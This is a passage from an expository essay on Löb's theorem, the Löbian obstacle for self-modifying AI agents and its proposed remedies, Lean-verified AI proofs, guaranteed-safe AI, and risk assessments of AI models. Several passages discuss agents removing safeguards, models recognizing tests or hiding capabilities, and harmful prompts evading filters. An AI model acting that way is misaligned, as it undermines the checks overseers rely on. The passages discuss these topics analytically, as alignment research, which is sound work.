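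The main objection is that a trivial selector also works. Given x, it checks whether x codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector writes out the check as a PA-proof. If x does, the selector extends the proof of 0 = 1 to a proof that x codes no such proof, which is possible because everything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, whether or not PA is consistent. Heck made a similar point about the statement "for every n, T proves that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1". Σ⁰₁ induction is enough to prove this statement for every theory T with a little arithmetic, including PA with the added axiom 0 = 1. Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood him, since he had considered this notion of consistency and rejected it.

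Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Ignjatović with first noting that PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". This implication is trivial when W is PA itself, so PA has a selector proof of its own consistency, but PA does not prove the implication when W is PA together with Con(PA), so no selector proof exists in that case.

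Artemov accepts that the trivial selector proves the series, but denies that it proves consistency, because the selector would produce a fake proof if x did code a contradiction. He requires a selector to come from a sound informal argument. He points out that logicians make a similar judgement when they reject contrived consistency sentences that a theory can prove by a trick. The comparison is fair, but it means that the informal argument is what distinguishes the two selectors, since PA proves the same kind of sentence about both. To conclude that no x codes a contradiction, one must also accept that all the PA-proofs the selector produces have true conclusions. This is unnecessary for a single x, which one can check directly, but for all x at once it amounts to using a reflection principle.

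His argument about nonstandard numbers also proves too much, because "for every x, x + 1 = 1 + x" ranges over nonstandard numbers in the same models, yet it is still a good way to express a fact about the ordinary ones. Artemov's proposal does help clarify which selector proofs Gödel's theorem excludes. Suppose PA could prove that all the proofs a selector produces use axioms from a single finite part of PA. PA also proves that part reliable, so it would then prove Con(PA). Gödel's theorem therefore excludes any selector proof for which PA can prove such a limit on the axioms. Artemov's own selector has no such limit, because it needs ever stronger induction axioms as the formulas in D become more complicated.

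The following table compares the four approaches.

| Approach | What it certifies | What provides the proof | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded length | No T-proof of n symbols or fewer ends in 0 = 1 | T, separately for each n | The proofs grow at least as fast as nᵋ, and longer contradictions remain possible |
| Finite parts | No proof from the first n axioms of PA ends in 0 = 1 | PA, separately for each n | No single proof covers every n |
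| Willard's theories | No proof of the permitted form in the theory ends in 0 = 1 | The theory itself, from a self-referential axiom | The theory lacks total multiplication or allows only restricted proofs, and the axiom's safety needs an outside proof |
| Artemov's series | For every x, PA has a proof that x does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1 | PA, in a single proof | Reaching Con(PA) would require a reflection principle |

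## Agents that must trust their successors: Löb's theorem and its remedies

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) circulated in 2013, examines how a program that acts only on proofs could approve a rewritten version of itself. To do so, the program needs a reflection principle for its own theory, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the theory cannot prove this principle if it is consistent.

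### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic, and let φ be any sentence. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent in T to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". A calculation can confirm the proof of ψ, so T also proves "T proves ψ". Hence T proves φ.
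2. This reasoning is elementary enough to formalize in T, so T proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with the previous line, this gives "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ.
4. By the first step, T proves φ.

Gödel's second theorem follows in two lines:

- If T proves Con(T), it proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because Con(T) denies the first half.
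- By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose a program controls a furnace and must keep the temperature at or below 900 degrees. Before each action, it searches for a proof in a theory T that the action meets this goal, and it acts only if it finds one. One possible action is to build a faster successor to take over the furnace. The successor would work the same way, using a theory T′.

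The agent cannot list everything the successor will do, since a successor whose every move it could foresee would hardly be worth building. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with turning this into a requirement, the Vingean principle. An agent must be able to trust a successor because of the successor's general properties, without predicting its actions. The agent can try to do so as follows:

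1. It inspects the successor's program and proves in T that, whatever action b the successor performs, T′ proves that b meets the goal.
2. It wants to prove in T that, whatever action b the successor performs, b meets the goal.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs to know that for every action b, if T′ proves that b meets the goal, then b does meet the goal.

The last statement is the reflection principle for T′, restricted to claims about the goal. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem applies to each action. T can prove "if T proves that b meets the goal, then b meets the goal" only if it already proves that b meets the goal. An agent whose theory proved this implication for every b would approve every action, including turning the gas up fully and leaving it there. An agent with a sensible theory therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy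 of itself.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found the same obstacle for agents that compare actions by expected utility, the average value of an action over its possible outcomes. Their agent has a fallback, such as doing nothing. A "suggester", which may be clever but need not be reliable, proposes an action with a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback, and a "verifier" checks the proof. If the agent's theory satisfied its own reflection principle, it would prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the fallback would be the worst possible policy.

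Uncertainty about the outside world does not change this. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) allows for the possibility that installing the successor fails, for example because a cosmic ray disturbs the hardware. The agent can include these failures in its average, but it must still prove that the successor's theory is sound, because the successor will act on proofs that do not exist yet.

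### A chain of three agents

The obstacle disappears if the successor's theory is weaker. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA together with the reflection principle for PA, and let T₂ be T₁ together with the reflection principle for T₁. Agents A₂, A₁ and A₀ use T₂, T₁ and T₀ respectively.

- A₀ performs an action only if PA proves that the action meets the goal.
- A₁ considers building A₀. It can prove that A₀ acts only on proofs in PA, and by the extra axioms of T₁, whatever PA proves about an action is true. So T₁ proves that building A₀ meets the goal.
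- A₂ considers building A₁, without knowing whether A₁ will run the furnace itself or build A₀. In either case, A₁ will have a proof in T₁ that its choice meets the goal, and the extra axioms of T₂ guarantee that the conclusion is true. So A₂ can build A₁.

The chain stops at A₀ because PA does not prove its own reflection principle. PA does prove the reflection principle for each finite subset of its axioms, so A₀ could build a successor that uses, for example, only the first thousand axioms. That successor would be even weaker than A₀.

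The same thing happens with other theories. If T proves the reflection principle for T′, then T also proves Con(T′), by applying the principle to 0 = 1. T′ therefore cannot contain all of T, because T would then prove its own consistency.

### The finitist's missing premise

The agent and Burgess's finitist lack a premise of exactly the same form, though the comparison appears neither in Burgess nor in the papers on successor agents. The finitist knows that every Π⁰₁ theorem of WKL₀ has a proof in PRA, and the agent knows that every action of its successor has a proof in T. Each wants to conclude that what has a proof is true. This requires the reflection principle for the theory in which the finitist or the agent reasons, which Löb's theorem rules out for both.

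The first remedy is also the same in both cases. A₁ can trust A₀ because T₁ proves that PA is reliable, just as the finitist can trust WKL₀* because PRA proves that EFA is reliable.

The finitist only has to decide what to believe and can wait to check each PRA proof, but the agent must decide, before its successor has found any proofs, whether to hand over the furnace.

### The procrastination paradox

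Agents can go wrong if they simply assume that their future reasoning will be correct. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent whose only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves its situation unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. Its future self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

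An agent that uses standard set theory cannot complete this argument because it cannot prove that its future self's conclusions are true, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares regard the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory avoids the paradox, and they warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Remedies that limit trust

The simplest remedy is to lengthen the chain. Fallenstein and Soares start from standard set theory as T₀ and add reflection principles up to T₇. An agent that starts with T₇ can justify seven rewrites of itself in this way, but no more. The number can be larger than seven, but it has to be chosen in advance, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

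A second remedy avoids the limit by having an agent trust its successor only on certain claims. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves the reflection principle for the next, but only for Π⁰₁ sentences, the class that Simpson used as his test. In a computable environment, one such sentence is that for every n, the furnace does not overheat in the first n hours. Each theory still proves the next one consistent, so in that sense the theories keep getting weaker, but the sequence never ends.

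Many goals are not obviously of this form. An agent that adds up rewards over an unlimited future, for example, has to compare two infinite sums. Fallenstein and Soares put this comparison in the required form when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their weights shrink quickly enough. With weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, everything after the third reward can add at most ⅛. An action is at least as good as the fallback exactly when, for every m and n, the weighted sum of its first m rewards plus the most that later rewards could add is at least the weighted sum of the fallback's first n rewards. If the rewards and weights are computable fractions, a calculation can check each case, so the comparison is Π⁰₁. The goal that someone eventually presses a button has no such form, which fits the lesson of the paradox.

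Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also contains a construction that lets the successor use the same theory as the agent. It adds to PA a symbol κ for a natural number whose value the theory leaves open. For every formula φ, the theory has an axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. The agent can thus rely on a proof of φ(κ) it has not seen, but only to conclude φ(κ − 1).

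These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, so every theorem of the theory is true for κ = 0. The axioms for κ = 1 require only this, so every theorem is also true for κ = 1, and by induction the same holds for every number.

Applied to the furnace, the construction allows each agent to act only if the theory proves that the furnace will stay safe for the next κ hours. Suppose a successor will take over in one hour.

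1. If κ is greater than 0, the successor's proof guarantees κ − 1 safe hours after the handover.
2. The present agent checks the first hour itself, which makes κ hours in total.
3. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

The agent can therefore approve a successor with the same theory. The argument does not justify putting off pressing the button, because "the button will be pressed within κ hours" is false for κ = 0 unless the agent presses it now. However, one has to state goals in terms of a limited period, and the theory proves its own consistency only on the assumption that κ is greater than 0, which it cannot prove.

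### A checker that never changes

Another remedy is to fix one part of the agent, a checker that requires a separate proof in a fixed theory T for every action. The agent may replace everything else, including the program that searches for proofs. To reduce the gas by 5 percent, for example, a new program must supply a proof that this step is safe. The checker never needs the general claim that all such proofs have true conclusions, because it examines each proof before the agent acts.

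The designers still have to trust T, and the agent can never replace the checker with a better one or hand control to a machine whose actions the checker does not see. The test for each action also cannot require a proof that everything the agent will do afterwards is safe, because the agent would then again have to reason about proofs it has not seen. Fallenstein and Soares make a related point about Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. If it does not rewrite itself, it continues to choose actions by proof, which makes it very hard to prove that any rewrite is better.

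*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes a similar rule for programming languages in which a running program can inspect and modify itself. If every modification must come with a proof, programmers can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. Amin thinks progress in program verification and language models makes this worth reconsidering.

### Is the definition of trust at fault?

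In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Rogers (2021) argued that the obstacle does not exist. No reasoner can prove that its logic describes the world correctly, because a logic consists only of symbols and rules, whose meaning comes from outside it. Any reasoner must therefore believe without proof that its logic is sound. This belief applies to proofs from any source, so an agent that relies on its own proofs in a logic L should rely equally on a successor's proofs in L. Rogers concluded that a definition of trust under which agents do not trust themselves "is clearly a bad definition".

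Demski replied in the discussion below the essay that the outcome depends on what the agent does with this belief. If "L is sound" becomes an axiom, the agent has a stronger logic L′. It can then trust agents that use L, but not agents that also use L′. If the axiom also covers the logic that results from adding it, that logic is inconsistent. If the agent doesn't use the belief in its reasoning, it behaves as before and still cannot approve a successor. Demski took trusting an agent to mean relying on it for critical tasks. Simple proof-based agents cannot do this, which Demski considered a fault in the agents and not in the definition.

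Rogers answered that the successor's beliefs do not matter as long as it acts only on valid proofs in L. Demski objected that this gives the successor a weaker logic than its builder, as in the chain. If the builder is also limited to L, it cannot prove that delegating is safe. Demski later admitted having been too stubborn about the definition of trust, and noted that the 2013 draft says only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present an obstacle.

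Rogers is right that confidence in a logic never comes from a proof within that logic, and this gives the designers of a fixed checker a reason to rely on it. But the 2013 draft was about how to design an agent that uses its confidence in a logic to approve a successor, and Rogers did not describe such an agent.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The first step of the proof above combines two things that T proves to obtain a third. This step fails if we replace "T proves" with "the agent is at least 95 percent sure", because an agent that is 95 percent sure of A and of "if A, then B" should be at least 90 percent sure of B, but not necessarily 95 percent.

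Armstrong did not show that such agents trust their successors. Fallenstein and Soares also report that a probabilistic system designed by Paul Christiano and colleagues to avoid the obstacle is still subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as before.

Demski and colleagues proved the first positive results of this kind for agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. The following game illustrates how such agents choose. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Committing to pay before the toss is worth $45 on average, but an agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay once it sees heads. Before the toss, such an agent would want to modify itself so that it would pay.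 An updateless agent doesn't need to, because it always chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

In one version of UDT, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour and not on how that behaviour comes about, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because every plan that includes self-modification has an equally good alternative without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one.

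Their main theorem concerns the original version of UDT, in which the agent chooses each response separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red and earns only $5. The theorem has to exclude such cases, and it relies on five assumptions.

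| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying oneself is worth exactly as much as only pretending to, and then giving the same response anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | Knowing only that a later response will be the one from the best pair of actions, the agent expects at least the value of that pair |
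| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best later response, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose whichever action has the highest expected utility |

Suppose a robot could rewire itself now so that it will shut off the gas whenever an alarm sounds. The proof compares this with its ordinary actions:

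1. By fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then shutting off the gas when the alarm sounds.
2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best pair consisting of an ordinary action now and some response to the alarm.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the robot can expect at least this much from some ordinary action now, if it knows only that its later response will be the one from the best pair.
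4. By the last two assumptions, the robot is already certain that this will be its response. So some ordinary action is at least as good as rewiring.

The robot does not need to know how it will respond to the alarm, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. But Demski and colleagues admit that faith in joint argmax comes close to violating it. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A real agent could hardly know this without enormous computing power. In this respect the theorem assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

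The conclusion is also weaker than the guarantee that proof-based agents needed. It excludes only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself. And it concerns what the agent expects from its choices, so a robot with wrong beliefs about the furnace may see no reason to modify itself even if it lets the furnace overheat.

### Weakening omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026) replaces the assumption of perfect knowledge with errors that shrink as the agent learns. If the agent undervalues its best later response by at most ε, its preference for self-modification is at most ε. Errors in the other steps add to this bound. For instance, on a scale from 0 to 1, errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 allow a preference of at most 0.04.

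The agent then faces the same kind of decision over many rounds. It estimates the value of each combination of actions and corrects the estimates using the rewards it receives. Under further assumptions, its average preference for self-modification tends to zero, but the preference can still be strong on rare occasions. An agent with the maximum preference of 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and none in between, would have an average of 0.004 after 1,000 rounds. One such round may be enough for the agent to remove a safeguard permanently.

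The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's action in one situation provides no information about its response in the other. *Tiling Without Omniscience* gives two ways to drop this assumption:

- The agent can restrict itself to situations in which its chosen action does at least as well as every ordinary alternative, whatever its other response turns out to be. It may then miss the best overall policy.
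- The agent can commit itself to trying every combination of ordinary actions and responses infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It never has to carry out an irreversible self-modification, because it can learn the value of one by pretending and then giving the response the modification would have forced. But it does have to try the bad combinations, which for the robot would include ignoring the alarm.

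All these results are about an agent that changes one of its own responses while its beliefs still come from the same learning process. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open what happens if a successor forms its own estimates by learning separately, although this is closer to the situation Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind.

Work on that case uses logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities behave like market prices, improving over time so that no trader with limited computing power can exploit them indefinitely. Demski's project description *Seeking Collaborators* mentions an earlier, limited result about self-trust for agents that make decisions using logical induction. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training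 programme MATS, he has since given less priority to perfecting updateless decision theory and now studies when one logical inductor should trust another. In this model, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress.

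## Whether alignment theory could settle for bounded and relative guarantees

Simpson responded to Gödel's theorem by keeping Hilbert's standard and justifying less mathematics. AI researchers could respond similarly to Löb's theorem by no longer looking for an agent that can certify its own reasoning in general and accepting two weaker kinds of assurance. A relative guarantee holds if a stated trusted base is sound. For example, WKL₀ is consistent if PRA is. A bounded guarantee covers only claims of a stated kind or proofs up to a stated size. For example, it might establish that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with 100 symbols or fewer.

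### Five questions about a guarantee

The reduction of WKL₀ to PRA suggests five questions to ask about any proposed safety guarantee.

| Question | Answer for WKL₀ |
|---|---|
| What is the trusted base? | PRA |
| Which claims does the guarantee cover? | Π⁰₂ sentences, which include all Π⁰₁ sentences |
| Is there a procedure that turns the untrusted reasoner's output into something the base can check? | Yes, Sieg's procedure turns a WKL₀ proof of such a sentence into a PRA proof |
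| What does the procedure cost? | Proofs grow moderately if they may keep quantifiers over numbers, but in the worst cases enormously if they may not |
| What does the guarantee leave out? | Theorems that need ACA₀, and the general claim that whatever PRA proves is true |

If such a procedure exists, we do not have to trust the reasoner, just as the finitist does not have to trust WKL₀. We can use the output of an AI system we do not trust if it comes with a proof that a trusted program can check.

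### AI-written proofs checked in Lean

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that a research system running a non-public Anthropic model reached a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. The conjecture states that if a polynomial takes bits as inputs and its values lie between 0 and 1, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree. A bit's influence measures how much flipping it changes the value. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

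In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it and understood it. He did not know how much PSI's software and the model had each contributed, but the certificate does not depend on that.

The trusted base here is Lean's kernel, a program that checks every step of a proof. The AI system writes the formal proof itself, so the proof needs no separate translation like Sieg's. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, and a person still has to check that this statement expresses the intended theorem.

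The definition of influence is one detail to check, as PSI's example f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃ shows. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.5 if influence means the average size of the change, but 0.25 if it means the average squared change. For x₁, which matters only when x₂ is 1, the two values are 0.1 and 0.02. The choice is harmless here because no change exceeds 1. The average size therefore lies between the average square and its square root, and switching definitions affects only the power in the conjecture.

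Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's last theorem but allows the numbers to be 0. It is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would accept no proof of it. A mistake that makes a hard statement easy is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof. Xena also reports that OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of the results it released in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary, so it does not confirm the main result.

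Checking a statement can itself be a large task. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

A Lean certificate also does not show that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The mismatch does not undermine the formal theorem, but a reader would have to check the written argument separately.

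The kernel can contain mistakes too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a missing check that made any false statement provable. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

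De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes several additional kernels that now come with Lean. Under close human supervision, Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, so the guarantee is relative, like the one for WKL₀. The official kernel checked the proof, so anyone who relies on the proof must trust the official kernel at least once.

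Checking proofs usually takes little compute. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library with 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But Anthropic's proof of Fermat's last theorem has over 13 million lines, and Xena reports that checking it required borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores. De Moura warns that the current method of checking with external kernels does not scale to developments this large.

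### Proofs relative to a model of the world

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would extend this kind of checking to actions in the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the model.

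Take the furnace that must stay at or below 900 degrees. Suppose that according to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 20 degrees a minute when the gas is on and falls when it is off. A controller reads the temperature once a minute and turns the gas off for the next minute if the reading is 870 or more. If the furnace starts at 890 degrees or less, it never gets hotter than 890:

1. If a reading is below 870, the temperature stays below 890 until the next reading.
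2. If a reading is from 870 to 890, the gas goes off and the temperature falls.
3. By induction, the temperature never exceeds 890.

This short proof covers every future minute, and a checker can verify it without knowing how an AI system came up with the controller. But the trusted base is much larger than in the Lean case because it includes the world model. If the gas valve sticks open, the furnace overheats even though the proof is still valid.

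Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work of this kind through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, one group of teams is defining languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates, and others are building tools and applications. Several theoretical projects have closed, including one on the core representation for the whole programme, and others are still active.

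One of the active projects studies supermartingale certificates, which extend the furnace argument to models that involve chance. In its simplest form, a certificate assigns every state a number that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any state, the average value of this number after one step must be no higher than its current value. If the number starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.001. The checker again has to examine only single steps.

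ARIA now describes the programme's aim as showing that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer and physical systems. That goal is ambitious but narrower than certifying a general-purpose AI system. A limited number of quantities can describe a furnace or a power grid, but a world model for an assistant that talks to millions of people would have to describe those people too.

### A risk assessment without a proof

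Developers of current AI models have no proof that their models are safe, so they rely on tests, monitoring and argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment of the risk from misaligned models with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered a sufficient range of threats.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the independent evaluator METR agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the report gave adequate grounds for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

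The five questions show how much this guarantee differs from a proof in Lean:

- **Trusted base.** It includes Anthropic's account of its own tests and the judgement of the people who assess them. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say they made no redactions and changed no conclusions.
- **Claims covered.** The assessment covers particular models at a particular time.
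- **Procedure.** No procedure turns a model's behaviour into a proof that the model is safe. Monitoring can catch particular harmful actions, but people have to judge how much it misses.
- **Cost.** Each assessment takes expert work and access to confidential information, and a more capable model needs a new one.
- **Omissions.** Anthropic lists four limitations, among them that models may recognize more often than expected that they are undergoing a test, and that their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models become larger.

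A guarantee that depends on a model's limited capabilities is like a proof that a theory has no contradiction of up to 100 symbols, which can be entirely correct without ruling out a contradiction of 101. The risk assessment is weaker than the proof, because a logician knows exactly where the bound lies, while evaluators have to estimate what a model can do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more access, again found that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

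### What the impossibility theorems leave open

Some authors argue that mathematics rules out anything better than bounded and relative guarantees. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) starts from a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is safe, under any definition of safety that some programs meet and others don't.

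For any program p, we can write a furnace controller that keeps the gas low while it runs p in the background and turns the gas fully up if p halts. This controller is safe exactly when p never halts, so an algorithm that could recognize every safe controller would solve the halting problem.

But designers can reject any controller that comes without a proof, including some safe ones, so they do not have to judge every program. The controller that turns off the gas at 870 degrees has a three-line proof. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier can be error-free, recognize every safe system, and be fast all at once. Designers who accept that some safe systems will be rejected make the same kind of concession as Simpson did when he decided to justify only part of mathematics.

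The following table lists the main theorems in the paper.

| What the theorem rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| An algorithm that correctly classifies every system as safe or unsafe | Proofs about particular systems, and checkers that reject some safe ones |
| A fast and exact method for checking every specification on a fixed finite machine, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty | Exhaustive search of small machines, and fast methods for simpler specifications |
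| For certain rules of self-modification, an algorithm that decides for every program whether the next modification leaves its safety status unchanged | Rules that permit only changes from an approved list |
| An unconditional guarantee from a tower of supervisors that modify themselves in such ways | Supervisors that do not modify themselves |
| A test on finitely many inputs that no unsafe system can pass | Checkers that read the program or a proof about it |

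In 2025 Melo and colleagues suggested avoiding Rice's theorem by using only programs that are certain to halt and work on finite domains. Gumbau Mezquita replies that one can then check any single machine by exhaustive search, but that no algorithm can decide which properties hold on all possible finite machines. This is true, but the claim that a property holds on every finite machine has the form of a Π⁰₁ sentence, and PRA proves many Π⁰₁ sentences even though no algorithm decides them all.

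The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This does not follow from the theorem about self-modification, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and each modification removes all outputs except the one for input 0. No algorithm can decide whether the current program is safe, but anyone who knows that it is can tell that the next one will not be.

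Other rules do make the future of a certified program undecidable, for instance if a modification makes the program wait for a computation that may never end. But designers can choose the rules. An agent could adopt a new heating schedule every day forever, and the same proof would apply as long as it kept the rule about 870 degrees. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem need not apply if the agent can make only a small, fixed set of changes, which would somewhat limit its ability to improve. The paper also calls it an empirical question whether any particular deployed system ever becomes unsafe.

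The argument about towers of supervisors assumes that a supervisor must be as capable as the system it checks, but a proof checker does not have to be. Lean's kernel can check a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture that it could never have discovered. The theorem about tests covers only verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. An unsafe controller might behave well in every test and badly otherwise, but a proof by induction covers all inputs. The theorem is a much better criticism of assessments that depend heavily on tests, like the one in Anthropic's report, than of proofs.

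Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies a version of Gödel's theorem to the filters that block forbidden requests to chatbots, and concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. The proof concerns statements of the form "every algorithm that outputs this prompt is longer than n". A filter may recognize a prompt as forbidden without being able to prove such a statement about it. For example, a simple search perfectly enforces a policy that forbids all prompts containing the word "bomb". People can ask about bombs without using the word, but that is a weakness of the policy, and Gödel's theorem is not needed to explain it. Vassilev still recommends adding newly discovered attacks to the policy, because this makes the attackers' task harder.

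### Is a fixed checker enough?

Even if the impossibility theorems leave room for limited guarantees, these may be too weak for self-modifying agents. Participants in online discussions of the Löbian obstacle have argued both sides.

Critics with experience in program verification point out that an agent can choose to propose modifications that are easy to check. For instance, it might propose replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one and supply a proof that both always return the same list. For more complicated changes, it could divide all possible situations into finitely many groups and list every transition that might occur between them. If no chain of transitions leads to an unsafe group, the change is safe. The list may include transitions that never happen in practice, so the checker may reject a safe change, but it will never accept an unsafe one.

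On this view, a checker that never changes is good enough for many purposes. A mathematician who uses AI to find proofs does not need a prover that can certify its successor, because Lean will check the successor's proofs too. Others have suggested keeping one level of a learning system fixed while everything below it becomes more capable. This might be enough for researchers who want a powerful system for a few important tasks and do not need it to redesign itself without limit.

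Defenders of the work on successor agents reply that they are concerned with much longer chains. The designers of the first agent cannot study the millionth, which may work on principles they do not understand. They would have to trust it on the grounds that each agent builds only safe successors. The first agent would need to reason in the same way about its descendants, and Löb's theorem obstructs this reasoning.

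Long chains also require extremely reliable checks. If an agent makes a billion changes to itself and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, about a thousand harmful changes will pass the checks. To keep the total risk below one in a thousand, the average risk per change must be below about one in a trillion. Ordinary human judgement is far less reliable than that, which is why the defenders expect such an agent to need something like formal proofs.

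Checking every step takes time as well. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an agent must either pause after each modification until the checker finishes or act for a while without a certificate. If a check takes ten minutes and the furnace can heat up by 20 degrees a minute, the temperature could rise by 200 degrees before the checker rejects the new controller. Pausing avoids this danger but may be too slow where agents compete or must respond quickly. The proofs may also be too long to write down, as the results on eliminating quantifiers show for some theorems.

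Much of this disagreement is about which kinds of agents to expect. The critics have a good case for systems that produce results people can check one at a time, such as mathematical proofs or furnace controllers. For an agent that redesigns itself without supervision, a fixed checker is adequate only if its specification covers everything that matters. A learned system may also contain processes that nobody designed. These could pursue their own aims without changing the program, and a checker that examines only program changes would then miss them.

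### The meaning of "safe"

The analogy with Hilbert's program is weakest in the specification. Logicians have argued about whether PRA captures finitary reasoning, but they agree on what its axioms are and what counts as a proof. They also know exactly what a consistency proof must exclude.

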